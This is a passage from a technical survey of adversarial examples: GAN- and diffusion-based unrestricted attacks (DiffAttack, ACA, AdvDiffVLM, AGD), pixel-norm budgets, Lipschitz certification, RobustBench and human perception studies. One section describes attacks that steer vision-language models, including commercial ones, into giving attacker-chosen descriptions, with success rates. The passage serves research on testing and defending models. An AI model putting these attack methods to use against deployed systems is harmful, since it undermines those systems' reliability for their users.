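Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with rules based on the part about labels. They argued that a safe system should never make a confident mistake on any clear input. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, which people can do reliably for almost any picture. Defenders had to publish their whole model. It could answer "bird", "bicycle" or abstain, but it had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, so it couldn't always abstain.

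Attackers could submit any image. If every human judge saw a clear bird and the model labeled it "bicycle", the model was eliminated. The first model to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. Because people had to check each image, each team could make only ten submissions a day. Images did not have to look natural, so an obviously doctored bird was a valid attack as long as all the judges still saw a bird.

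### Images made from scratch

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, added a condition on appearance. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, o(x) the label that people give to x, and f(x) the classifier's label. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image in the set

{ x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

The definition mentions no original, so the attacker does not need one. For example, an attacker could make a new stop sign with a different font or size instead of putting stickers on an existing one.

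Song and colleagues made their images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator turns a list of random numbers, z, and a label into a picture. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these pictures from real ones, which forces the generator to improve. Their version also has an auxiliary classifier that learns to recognise the intended label. The attack searches for the z that minimises

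L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.

L₀ is low when the network under attack gives the wrong label the attacker wants, and L₂ is low when the auxiliary classifier gives the right one. L₁ is the average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), which penalises any number in z that differs by more than ε from its value in a random starting point z⁰. Without L₁, the search might produce the same picture every time.

*AT-GAN* (2019) points out that a picture can satisfy the auxiliary classifier and still look unrealistic to people. To check for this, Song and colleagues had five online workers label each picture and took the majority vote. They tested two MNIST networks with proofs of robustness to small pixel changes. With a budget of 0.1, the proofs limited any attack's success rate to 35.0% on one network and 5.8% on the other. The generated digits succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, counting only those that people read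 as intended. The proofs remain valid because they cover small changes to existing images, and these digits were new. The generator was least reliable for the digit 1, where people confirmed only about half the images.

An ordinary attack can also succeed more often with a larger budget. Song and colleagues raised PGD's budget until it fooled one of the networks about as often as their own attack, then showed people an attacked digit next to a real one. People picked out the PGD digit 92.9% of the time and the generated digit 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The generated digits also rarely fooled two ordinarily trained networks they were not designed for, which labelled 95.1% and 92.7% of them correctly.

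### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most generative attacks since 2023 use diffusion models, which produce better pictures than GANs. To train one, a program adds noise to real pictures:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · n.

Here x₀ is the picture, n is random noise, and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. The network learns to predict n from x_t. Given a prediction n̂, the program can estimate the clean picture:

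x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · n̂) / √a_t.

If a_t is 0.25, a pixel of 0.8 with noise of 0.4 becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × 0.4 = 0.746, and a perfect prediction of the noise would recover the 0.8. Predictions are rough when the image is very noisy, so the program removes only a little noise and then predicts again. When it starts from pure noise, this process creates a new picture, and a text prompt can steer it.

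Stable Diffusion, the open model behind most of these attacks, works on a compressed form of the picture rather than directly on its pixels. An encoder turns the picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder turns the denoised latent back into pixels. *Latent Magic* (2023) repeats the claim by Stable Diffusion's designers that this compression drops details people cannot see and keeps the picture's content.

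To edit an existing photograph, an attacker needs a noisy latent that denoising will turn back into that photograph. The attacker can get one by running DDIM, a denoising method that adds no fresh randomness, backwards from the photograph towards noise. Changing this latent a little and denoising it again usually produces a plausible picture with slightly different content.

### DiffAttack

Jianqi Chen, Hao Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, built DiffAttack on this procedure. It goes back only five of DDIM's 20 steps, then adjusts the latent in 30 rounds to minimise

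α · L_attack + β · L_transfer + γ · L_structure.

L_attack falls as a substitute classifier's error grows. The other two terms use attention maps, which show how strongly parts of the diffusion model's input influence one another. Cross-attention maps link the words of the prompt to regions of the picture, so the map for "goldfish" is strongest over the fish. L_transfer is the variance of this map. Minimising it spreads the attention evenly instead of concentrating it on the object. This disruption of the diffusion model is meant to make the picture also fool classifiers that weren't used to create it.

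Self-attention maps link regions of the picture to each other and capture its layout. To preserve that layout, L_structure penalizes the squared difference between the maps for the altered latent and those for an untouched copy.

The table shows results for 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs attacked using ResNet-50 and tested on ten other networks. FID compares the statistics of a set of pictures with those of real ImageNet photographs, and a lower score means a closer match.

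| Attack | Accuracy of the other networks | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 57.8 |
| PerC-AL | 87% | 58.2 |
| NCF | 58% | 70.9 |
| S²I-FGSM, the strongest pixel attack | 41% | 79.8 |
| DiffAttack | 39% | 62.6 |

DiffAttack's lead over the pixel attack is small, and pixel attacks did better when Inception-v3 or ConvNeXt was the substitute. Its advantage in FID is clearer, but FID doesn't compare an image with its own original, so it can't show whether a particular change is visible.

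The attention maps also matter less than the design suggests. Adding little noise in the first place does most to preserve the picture. Going back five steps instead of ten lowered the FID from 97.9 to 66.7, while the self-attention term and a more accurate reconstruction together then lowered it only to 62.3. Spreading the cross-attention reduced other networks' accuracy from 66.5% to 65.4%.

DiffAttack's images resisted purification well. Cleaning them with a diffusion model restored 14 points of Inception-v3's accuracy, compared with 21 to 56 points for pixel attacks. Jianqi Chen and colleagues attribute this to the denoising that the images have already been through. But cleaning restored only 15 points for NCF's recoloured images, which had not been denoised, so smooth changes may be enough to resist purification.

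### ACA and the surface of natural images

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Zhaoyu Chen, Bo Li and colleagues, 2023) treats natural images as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all arrangements, and uses Stable Diffusion to approximate that surface. Its attack, ACA, moves a photograph along the surface and can change its shapes, textures and colours together.

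ACA goes back through all 50 of its denoising steps. Small errors build up over such a long path, partly because Stable Diffusion exaggerates the influence of the prompt. At each step it predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and combines them as

7.5 · n̂(prompt) − 6.5 · n̂(empty).

The program corrects the errors by tuning the numbers that represent the empty prompt until denoising retraces the path back to the photograph. This reconstruction alone raises the networks' average error rate only from 6.8% to 7.4%.

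The attack then adds a change δ to the noisy latent, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.1, and searches for the δ that most increases the substitute classifier's loss. Computing the exact gradient would require working backwards through all 50 steps, which takes too much memory. If the predicted noise in the formula for x̂₀ above stays fixed, changing x_t by one unit changes x̂₀ by 1/√a_t, or about 14.58 at the noisy end. ACA uses this constant in place of the gradient through the 50 steps, a shortcut called the skip gradient.

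The constant makes no difference, because the update uses only the sign of each entry. In effect, the program finds a change to the finished latent that would harm the classifier, then applies it to the noisy latent instead. This ignores how the predicted noise responds to the change, but it works well enough in practice. ACA images made on four substitute networks fooled other networks 54% to 59% of the time on average, compared with 35% to 42% for NCF. Across eleven defences and specially trained networks, ACA averaged 58% and NCF 31%. ACA took about two minutes per picture, twelve times as long as NCF.

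The evidence on quality is weaker. Five programs that rate photographs all scored ACA's pictures above the originals; NIMA gave them 5.54 and the originals 5.15. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues suggest that the edits resemble the retouching in the photographs that trained some of these programs. If so, the scores measure how attractive a picture is and can't show that it is faithful to the original. Chen's team also found cases where the main object changed, perhaps because an automatic caption described it badly. Their success rate counts every misclassified picture, so it may include some whose true label changed.

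### An attack as a product of two probabilities

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, derive a generative attack from the older pixel-norm ones. They draw adversarial images at random from a distribution with the density

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x).

The victim term, p_vic, is proportional to exp(−c · f(x)), where f is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. The closeness term, p_dis, is high for images similar to the original. If p_dis is proportional to exp(−D), where D is the distance from the original, then

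log p_adv(x) = −c · f(x) − D(x) + constant.

The most probable image is therefore the one that minimises D + c · f, the same sum that Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises. When D is the squared ℓ2 distance, p_dis is a bell curve centred on the original, so changes of equal size are equally likely in every direction. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik replace this bell curve with a generative model that has learned which variations keep the subject the same.

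For MNIST, they train a model on shifted, rotated and bent copies of the digit under attack. For ImageNet, they fine-tune a diffusion model on the single photograph. At each of its T denoising steps, they shift the model's prediction by

(c/T) · Σ · g,

where Σ is the variance of the noise at that step and g is the direction that lowers f, calculated from the estimated clean picture. A larger c gives the classifier more influence and the original less.

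On MNIST, they tuned every attack so that people still read about 90% of the digits correctly, which makes the success rates easier to compare. Against an adversarially trained network, their method had a 100% success rate because it discards samples that fail, while the rate was 25% for PGD and 29% for stAdv. On a network with certified robustness, which they had not used to make the images, the success rate was 39%, compared with 11% for PGD.

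For ImageNet, people also saw each altered photograph next to its original and said which one they thought a computer had modified. The last column gives the share of wrong answers, which would be 50% if people could not tell the two apart.

| Attack | Fooled ResNet-50, used to make the images | Fooled other networks, average | People chose the wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 94.2% | 66.2% | 2.6% |
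| cAdv | 93.3% | 55.2% | 16.9% |
| ColorFool | 90.4% | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| Their method, c = 5 | 84.5% | 51.6% | 31.2% |
| Their method, c = 10 | 88.4% | 55.9% | 28.3% |
| Their method, c = 20 | 91.3% | 59.6% | 25.4% |

Their pictures were much harder to spot than the recoloured ones, but even with the gentlest setting, people chose correctly 69% of the time. Raising c made the pictures fool more networks but fewer people. The comparison does not include DiffAttack or ACA.

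### Budgets that moved into latent space

Several of these "unrestricted" attacks still restrict the size of the change. ACA limits the ℓ∞ norm of its change to the noisy latent and penalises the squared distance between the finished picture and the original. Song and colleagues' attack discourages large moves away from z⁰. DiffAttack has no fixed numerical limit, but going back only a few steps has a similar effect.

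A latent budget gives a much weaker guarantee about the picture than an ℓ∞ budget on pixels, which caps the change to every value. ACA's limit is 0.1, about a tenth of the typical size of the noise in the latent. By the attack's own approximation, denoising multiplies the change by 14.58, so a change of 0.1 could grow to about 1.5 in the finished latent. The decoder then turns that into pixel changes of no fixed size.

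Fazlija and colleagues still count attacks with a latent budget as unrestricted because, in their view, the budget keeps the image realistic but doesn't keep its pixels close to the original's. They also want more research on the drawbacks of these budgets.

### A definition that needs people

Fazlija and colleagues found that researchers used the word "unrestricted" loosely, and wrote a formal definition. It starts with an image x that has exactly one correct label, which the model f gives. The attacker produces x′ by a transformation that no pixel norm defines. P_H(y | x) is the share of people who give x the label y, and R_H is a person's rating of how modified an image looks. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

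1. The label is kept: the most common human label is the same for x and x′.
2. The model is wrong: f(x′) differs from that label.
3. The change is imperceptible: |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ, where E is the average and Δ is a chosen tolerance.

The tolerance is 0.2. If the originals had an average rating of 1.0, for instance, altered images averaging 1.15 would pass and those averaging 1.5 would fail. The comparison with real images matters because people also suspect some unaltered photographs. Many ImageNet pictures have low resolution or odd lighting, and an attacked picture only has to look as normal as they do. But if the average covers all the pictures an attack makes, a few obvious fakes can pass along with many good ones.

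Every condition depends on people's answers, so an attacker can only use a generative model or an automatic score to guess whether an image qualifies, and then ask people. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that this takes 18 minutes per participant, and they screen out people with colour blindness, who might miss many of the changes.

Fazlija and colleagues note that the papers on both DiffAttack and ACA relied on automatic measures alone. *AdvDiffuser* reports success rates near 100% against the most robust models on RobustBench, but as with stAdv, a high success rate without a limit on distortion means little until people have checked the pictures. None of the three diffusion-based attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tried in their own test met the tolerance.

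The definition compares each image with an original, so it excludes images made from scratch. Song and colleagues' digits therefore count as unrestricted adversarial examples under their own definition but not under this one.

### Attacks on vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture, so an attacker can aim for a whole sentence instead of a label. AdvDiffVLM, the attack in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Pang and colleagues, 2024), first generates a picture of what the attacker wants the model to describe. It then adds noise to the photograph and denoises it, pushing it at each step towards the target picture, as measured by several versions of CLIP. A mask spreads the changes across the whole picture and keeps them small in the most important regions. The attack was five to ten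 times faster than the pixel attacks it was compared with, and it also worked on commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4V.

Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks*, object that AdvDiffVLM can leave the target visible in the altered photograph, as with the motorcycle in their example. Their own attack, AGD, mixes the target into the predicted noise during only the last few denoising steps. Noise contains both fine and coarse detail, so they expect blurring to remove less of the attack.

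The table shows the share of pictures for which each model gave the attacker's chosen answer. MF-ii is an older attack that changes pixel values directly.

| Model | MF-ii | ACA | AdvDiffVLM | AGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 90.7% | 35.7% | 84.4% | 95.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 87.9% | 25.9% | 66.2% | 89.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 34.1% | 17.1% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 76.1% | 31.1% | 57.4% | 88.0% |
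| Qwen2-VL | 24.2% | 4.7% | 16.4% | 30.5% |

The pixel attack did better than AdvDiffVLM on four of the five models, so using a diffusion model does not guarantee a stronger attack. ACA's low scores are less surprising, since it was designed only to cause errors, not to produce particular answers. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Qwen2-VL, the newest, was the hardest to fool. Xia and colleagues state an ℓ∞ limit on the pixels when they define the problem, but their algorithm never enforces it. It relies instead on altering only a few steps to keep the picture close to the original.

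Some attacks with "diffusion" in their description add ordinary noise to pictures instead of editing them in this way. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes one such generator, which borrows only the large-scale training typical of diffusion models. Its images fooled five open vision-language models and four commercial ones.

### Other places to push

Attackers can also change other parts of the generative model's input. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) encodes the photograph with Stable Diffusion's encoder, adjusts the latent to fool a substitute classifier, and decodes the result without any denoising. To help the images fool other networks, it tests them under random transformations and occasionally smooths the latent.

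*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) changes the text instead. The attack adds an invented word to a simple prompt and adjusts the word's meaning until Stable Diffusion reconstructs the X-ray as an image that a disease classifier gets wrong. Jianqi Chen and colleagues had rejected this approach because changes to the text rarely fooled unfamiliar networks. This matters less for the X-ray attack, which uses the gradients of the classifier it targets. The result may be harder to judge than an altered everyday photograph, because most people cannot tell whether an altered X-ray still shows the same disease.

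Other work tries to keep the edited picture closer to the original. *ScoreAdv* (2025) blends in a reference image at each denoising step, and *TRAIL* (2025) updates the diffusion model on the target images during the attack. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik make a similar update before the attack. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* treats visual consistency and attack strength as conflicting goals, and warns that optimising both may strengthen the attack by lowering image quality.

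*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) applies generation from scratch beyond photographs, to the laser scans that some vehicles use to measure distance. Diffusion-based changes can also be protective. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses them to stop vision-language models from working out where someone took a photograph.

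## Why most work still uses pixel norms

Most researchers still use pixel norms, which take one line of arithmetic to check, whereas checking an image against the definition by Fazlija and colleagues takes a panel of people. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had. A fifth assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, which Sen, Zhu and colleagues dispute based on their own experiment. The rest gave no reason.

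Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that researchers still default to p = 1, 2 or infinity. They add that researchers often pick the budget arbitrarily and justify it by looking at some examples. They tested values of p from 1 to 2, looking for changes that are both smooth and concentrated in few pixels, which should make them harder to see. Almost nobody uses values between 1.3 and 1.5, but these usually gave the best compromise between smoothness and concentration.

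Attacks on the newest vision-language models also use pixel budgets. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) alter a photograph so that a model describes a different picture, chosen by the attacker. Their attack succeeded on 60% of images against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 97% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The ℓ∞ budget was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. At the usual 4/255, the attack remained weak against GPT-6 Astra. Apart from a small study with people, the budget was the only check on whether the changes were visible.

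Habit explains much of this, but there is also a reasoned case for the norm, which Mangal and colleagues set out most fully.

### A minimal requirement

Mangal and colleagues accept that many harmless changes, such as rotations, lie outside any small norm budget, but they argue that a model used where security matters should at least withstand the changes within it. If a change is too small for anyone to see, it can't have altered what the picture shows, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. On this view, testing a model with such changes can reveal a flaw but can't show that the model is safe.

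Critics say the pixel norm is too weak a threat model because it excludes changes that real attackers can make, such as rotating the image. They also call it too strong because it assumes the attacker can set every pixel value separately, which requires complete control of the model's input.

The first complaint barely weakens the case for a minimal requirement, which doesn't have to cover everything. The second is more serious. If an attacker can only put stickers on road signs, a car's camera system might be safe from that attacker even though its network fails on pixel noise, so robustness to pixel noise is not a minimum for that system. The minimal-requirement argument works best where the attacker supplies the image file, for instance by uploading it to a website.

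Whether robustness to pixel-norm attacks is a good minimum requirement depends partly on the budget. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that some CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their label. If so, even an ideal classifier would have some answers scored as wrong on the field's most common test, and a smaller budget would make a better minimum.

Mangal and colleagues give another argument, which doesn't assume an attacker. They imagine a classifier that labels a photograph of a cat "dog" because there is a tennis ball in it. Tennis balls often appear with dogs, but nobody would use one to tell a dog from a cat. When faint noise changes a label, the network must likewise be relying on something unrelated to the object. This is as good a reason to test small rotations and changes of hue as it is to test small pixel changes, so it doesn't favour pixel norms over other measures.

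They also cite studies in which robustness to small pixel changes was associated with better transfer to new tasks, predictions that were easier to interpret, and sometimes more robustness to changes outside the norm. These studies, too, support training against pixel noise, but they don't compare it with training against anything else. The training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

### Exact steps for the attacker

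Each round of PGD takes the step that raises the loss most, then brings the image back within the budget. With a pixel norm, both operations have exact one-line formulas.

If g is the gradient of the loss, a small step δ raises the loss by about gᵀδ, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. The best step of size α is

ℓ∞: δ = α · sign(g)
ℓ2: δ = α · g/‖g‖₂.

In the ℓ∞ step, familiar from FGSM and PGD, each value can change by the full α regardless of the others. The ℓ2 norm limits the combined size of the changes, so the loss rises most when each value changes in proportion to its gradient. For a two-pixel image with gradient g = (3, −4) and α = 0.5, the ℓ∞ step is (0.5, −0.5), which raises the loss by 3.5, and the ℓ2 step is (0.3, −0.4), which raises it by 2.5.

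Suppose the step ends at an image w that is too far from the original x. The nearest allowed image z is

ℓ∞: zᵢ = min(max(wᵢ, xᵢ − ε), xᵢ + ε)
ℓ2: z = x + (w − x) · min(1, ε/‖w − x‖₂).

To keep a change within a set limit, the ℓ∞ rule clips each value separately, while the ℓ2 rule scales down the whole change. With a limit of 0.5, a change of (0.6, −0.8) becomes (0.5, −0.5) under the ℓ∞ rule and (0.3, −0.4) under the ℓ2 rule.

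Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. For ℓ∞, clipping them to this range still gives the nearest allowed image. For ℓ2, clipping keeps the image within the budget but may not give the best one available. Eilers and colleagues use a method that finds the best step within both the budget and the pixel range for any p above 1, and it takes little longer than sorting the pixel values.

With a pixel norm, an attack can compute each step and the projection back into the allowed set exactly. With LPIPS, both need several rounds of approximation, so an attack may fail because the classifier is robust or because the approximation is poor. A pixel-norm attack can still miss adversarial images, because following the gradient can leave it stuck, but inexact steps are not the cause. This makes robust accuracy easier to interpret, though it isn't evidence that the norm allows the right images.

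### Proving that a label cannot change

When an attack fails on a picture, a better one may still succeed. A certificate rules this out by proving that no change within a given distance can alter that picture's label. For pixel norms, the proof takes only a short argument.

Let F(x) be the network's list of logits, and suppose that they never change by more than K times the change in the picture:

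‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂.

K is called a Lipschitz constant. Let M be the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. If the change δ moves the highest logit by a and a rival's by b, the gap between them changes by a − b. Since √(a² + b²) is at most K‖δ‖₂, and |a − b| is never more than √2 · √(a² + b²), the gap shrinks by at most √2 · K‖δ‖₂. The label therefore cannot change as long as

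‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 · K).

Suppose K = 1 and the network gives "cat" a logit of 2.0, "dog" 1.4 and every other class less than 1.4. The margin is 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.6/√2 = 0.424, or about 108/255. No change with a smaller ℓ2 norm can alter the answer. If K were 10, the same logits would give a radius of 0.042. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for every ℓp norm. For ℓ∞, the √2 becomes 2, and K has to be measured in that norm as well.

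Finding a useful K is difficult. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix has a Lipschitz constant equal to the most the matrix can stretch any input, and common activation functions don't increase distances. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K for the network. But this product is usually far too high, because the input that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Ten layers that can each double a distance give K = 1,024, and the certified radius in the example falls to 0.0004.

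Researchers therefore design networks around the certificate. They usually use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so K is 1 however many layers there are. Training then has to produce large margins. Scaling up the logits doesn't help, because K rises by the same factor.

A proof can also come from an exact search through everything a network could do, but this is impractical for large networks. Mangal and colleagues cite tests in which leading programs needed up to five minutes per picture and still solved at most 80% of cases on a small network. Another method, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers, and the certified radius grows as the vote becomes more one-sided. But Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable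 Robustness*, point out that its certificates usually carry a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and that the method is so slow that researchers typically test it on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images, whereas a Lipschitz certificate needs a single pass through the network.

### What a certificate is worth

A system can compute the certificate for each incoming picture and decline to answer if the certified radius is smaller than the budget. If an attacker alters a picture within the budget and the system still answers, the original picture lies within the certified radius of the altered one, so the network gives both the same label. The attacker may still be able to make the system decline.

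Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows only that the network's label is stable, and that a network can have a large certified radius around a picture it confidently mislabels. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two are nearly equal for one small network from 2020 listed by RobustBench. With perturbations of up to 8/255, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

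The proof above also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their calculations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found pictures where this rounding invalidates certificates issued by a formally verified program. Someone who controls the network's weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard budgets. Murray's corrected method accounts for rounding and still takes only milliseconds per picture, but it was tested only on simple networks of fully connected layers.

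Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the best Lipschitz results in *LipNeXt*. They keep the matrices orthogonal throughout training, which let them build networks with up to two billion parameters. All the budgets below are ℓ2.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
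| ImageNet, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Progress has been fast, and in 2021 a leading method certified 58.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. But that budget is tiny. An attacker can change 1,296 of the picture's 3,072 values by one level each, or one value by 36 levels. Changing every value by one level would exceed the budget, and the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes about twelve times as large in ℓ2 distance. In a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph, 1,296 values are less than 1% of the total.

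Making the networks certifiable also lowers their accuracy. The ordinary ImageNet network in Engstrom and colleagues' rotation tests labelled 76.0% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 57.0% here. Mangal and colleagues argue that this loss is not inevitable. If pictures of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, some function labels them all correctly and has a certified radius equal to the distance at which its label changes. They acknowledge that a network may be unable to learn such a function in practice.

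Modern vision-language models are even harder to certify. They rely on attention, in which the picture determines how strongly its parts influence one another. Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, because its response to a small change can grow without limit. Some replacements do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

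### Why "looks the same" is hard to certify

Proving that a classifier resists every harmless change to a picture requires an exact definition of harmless. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can supply one, because there is no formula for whether two pictures mean the same thing to a person. A second neural network could be used to decide, but an attacker might fool both it and the classifier, and the proof would then cover the wrong set of pictures.

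This is a strong objection to treating a network's judgement as human judgement, but it doesn't rule out proofs about perceptual distances. The set of images within an LPIPS distance of 0.5 from an original is exactly defined, even if people would say some of them don't belong. If a classifier's logits never changed by more than K times the LPIPS distance, the argument above would give a certified radius of M/(√2 · K) in LPIPS. The proof would be sound, but its guarantee would apply to LPIPS distance rather than to similarity as people judge it.

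A pixel-norm certificate has the same limitation, since it is a proof about Euclidean distance. Its advantage is that at a small enough budget, people can be confident that every image it covers shows the same object, and no attacker can tamper with the distance measurement. But it leaves out nearly all the changes that people wouldn't mind, including the stripes shifted by one pixel.

### Certificates for rotations

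Some of those changes can still be certified. A single number, the angle, describes every rotated version of a photograph, even though those versions do not form a ball around it in any pixel norm. Mangal and colleagues point to work that limits such numbers instead of the pixels, so that "every rotation of up to 30 degrees" becomes an interval from −30 to 30. They call pixel-norm robustness the bedrock for other kinds of robustness because the same methods apply to these intervals.

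A pixel-norm certificate can even help prove robustness to rotation. Suppose that rotating a picture changes it by an ℓ2 distance of at most 2 per degree, and that the network has a certified radius of just over 0.1 at every angle tested. Each test then covers angles within 0.05 degrees, so testing 600 angles, spaced 0.1 degrees apart, proves that the label stays the same from −30 to 30 degrees. A Lipschitz certificate takes one pass through the network, so the whole proof takes 600 passes.

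The same approach would work for a single hue shift applied to a whole picture, but the number of tests grows rapidly as the attacker gains more numbers to adjust. If horizontal and vertical shifts each needed 600 values, as the angle does, covering all the combinations would take 600 × 600 × 600 = 216 million tests. A flow field on a CIFAR-10 image has 2,048 adjustable numbers, which makes such a search impossible, so a proof would need some other way to cover the whole set at once.

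The bedrock argument is therefore right about method, but it is easy to overstate. An ordinary certificate for the unrotated picture doesn't protect against rotation. In this example, a one-degree turn could move the picture fourteen times as far as a budget of 36/255 allows.

### One budget, one ranking

A fixed norm and budget also let researchers compare defences from different groups. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, which needs no manual tuning. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so it can expose defences that merely make the gradient useless.

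In April 2026, an undefended network scored zero on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The 2017 defence by Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy, and the leading model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, kept 73.71%. Four published defences kept less than 2%, and without a common test they might still look like progress. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the best score was 42.66%.

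AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even within the perturbation budget it tests. MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but its accuracy fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, and the leaderboard ranks it second. Another defence's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers tested it on images made against a related model.

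Small differences in the test can also make scores incomparable. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a network that behaves randomly, so it uses a version of AutoAttack for random models, which averages over repeated runs. Its score of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 looks like a record but isn't comparable with the leaderboard's figures, which are for models that always give the same answer to the same picture.

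A model's ranking under one norm doesn't show how well it does under others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under several norms and found an average "worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points. More than half of the models in Bunzel's tally (98 of 186) are for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm, and only 20 are for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 norm.

One remedy is to keep the norm but test at a range of budgets instead of just one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) plots accuracy against the size of the budget, which shows where each defence fails. Borji wants similar curves for visible changes too, arguing that the usual test rewards models only for coping with imperceptible ones.

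Pixel norms suit leaderboards because two laboratories that compute the ℓ∞ norm of the same perturbation always get the same number. A leaderboard could set an LPIPS budget instead, but its organisers would first have to agree on the network that measures the distance. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, that choice greatly changed one classifier's accuracy.

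## Whether people notice the changes

Only experiments with people can show whether they notice changes with a small pixel norm. Researchers have run several such experiments, and have also tested people on bent, recoloured and generated pictures. Some researchers asked participants what a picture shows, others whether two pictures differ, and others whether a picture looks edited, so an attack can do well in one study and badly in another.

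### Same norm, different object

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 399 people to label small pictures. Some participants saw only unaltered pictures, and others saw only ordinary adversarial images, made to fool a network. The rest saw pictures that were about as far from the originals as the adversarial images were, measured by the same norm, but were made to mislead people as well.

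For the ℓ0 norm, a member of the team altered digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible and checking the network's answer while editing. For the other two norms, a program steered the attack towards pictures with a low structural similarity index (SSIM), and steered the ordinary adversarial images towards a high one. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two pictures. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

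| Limit on the change | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The hand-edited digits differed from the originals in about 35 of 784 pixels, slightly fewer than the ordinary attack changed. People nearly always read an edited digit as a different digit from the original, and rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for unaltered digits.

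The results for photographs are harder to apply to current tests because the budgets were so large. An ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times RobustBench's budget for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels, three times the usual 8. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller budgets might not mislead people. But people labelled two sets of pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from their originals with 89% and 57% accuracy, so the distance alone cannot predict what people will see. The study shows only how people labelled the pictures, not whether they noticed the changes.

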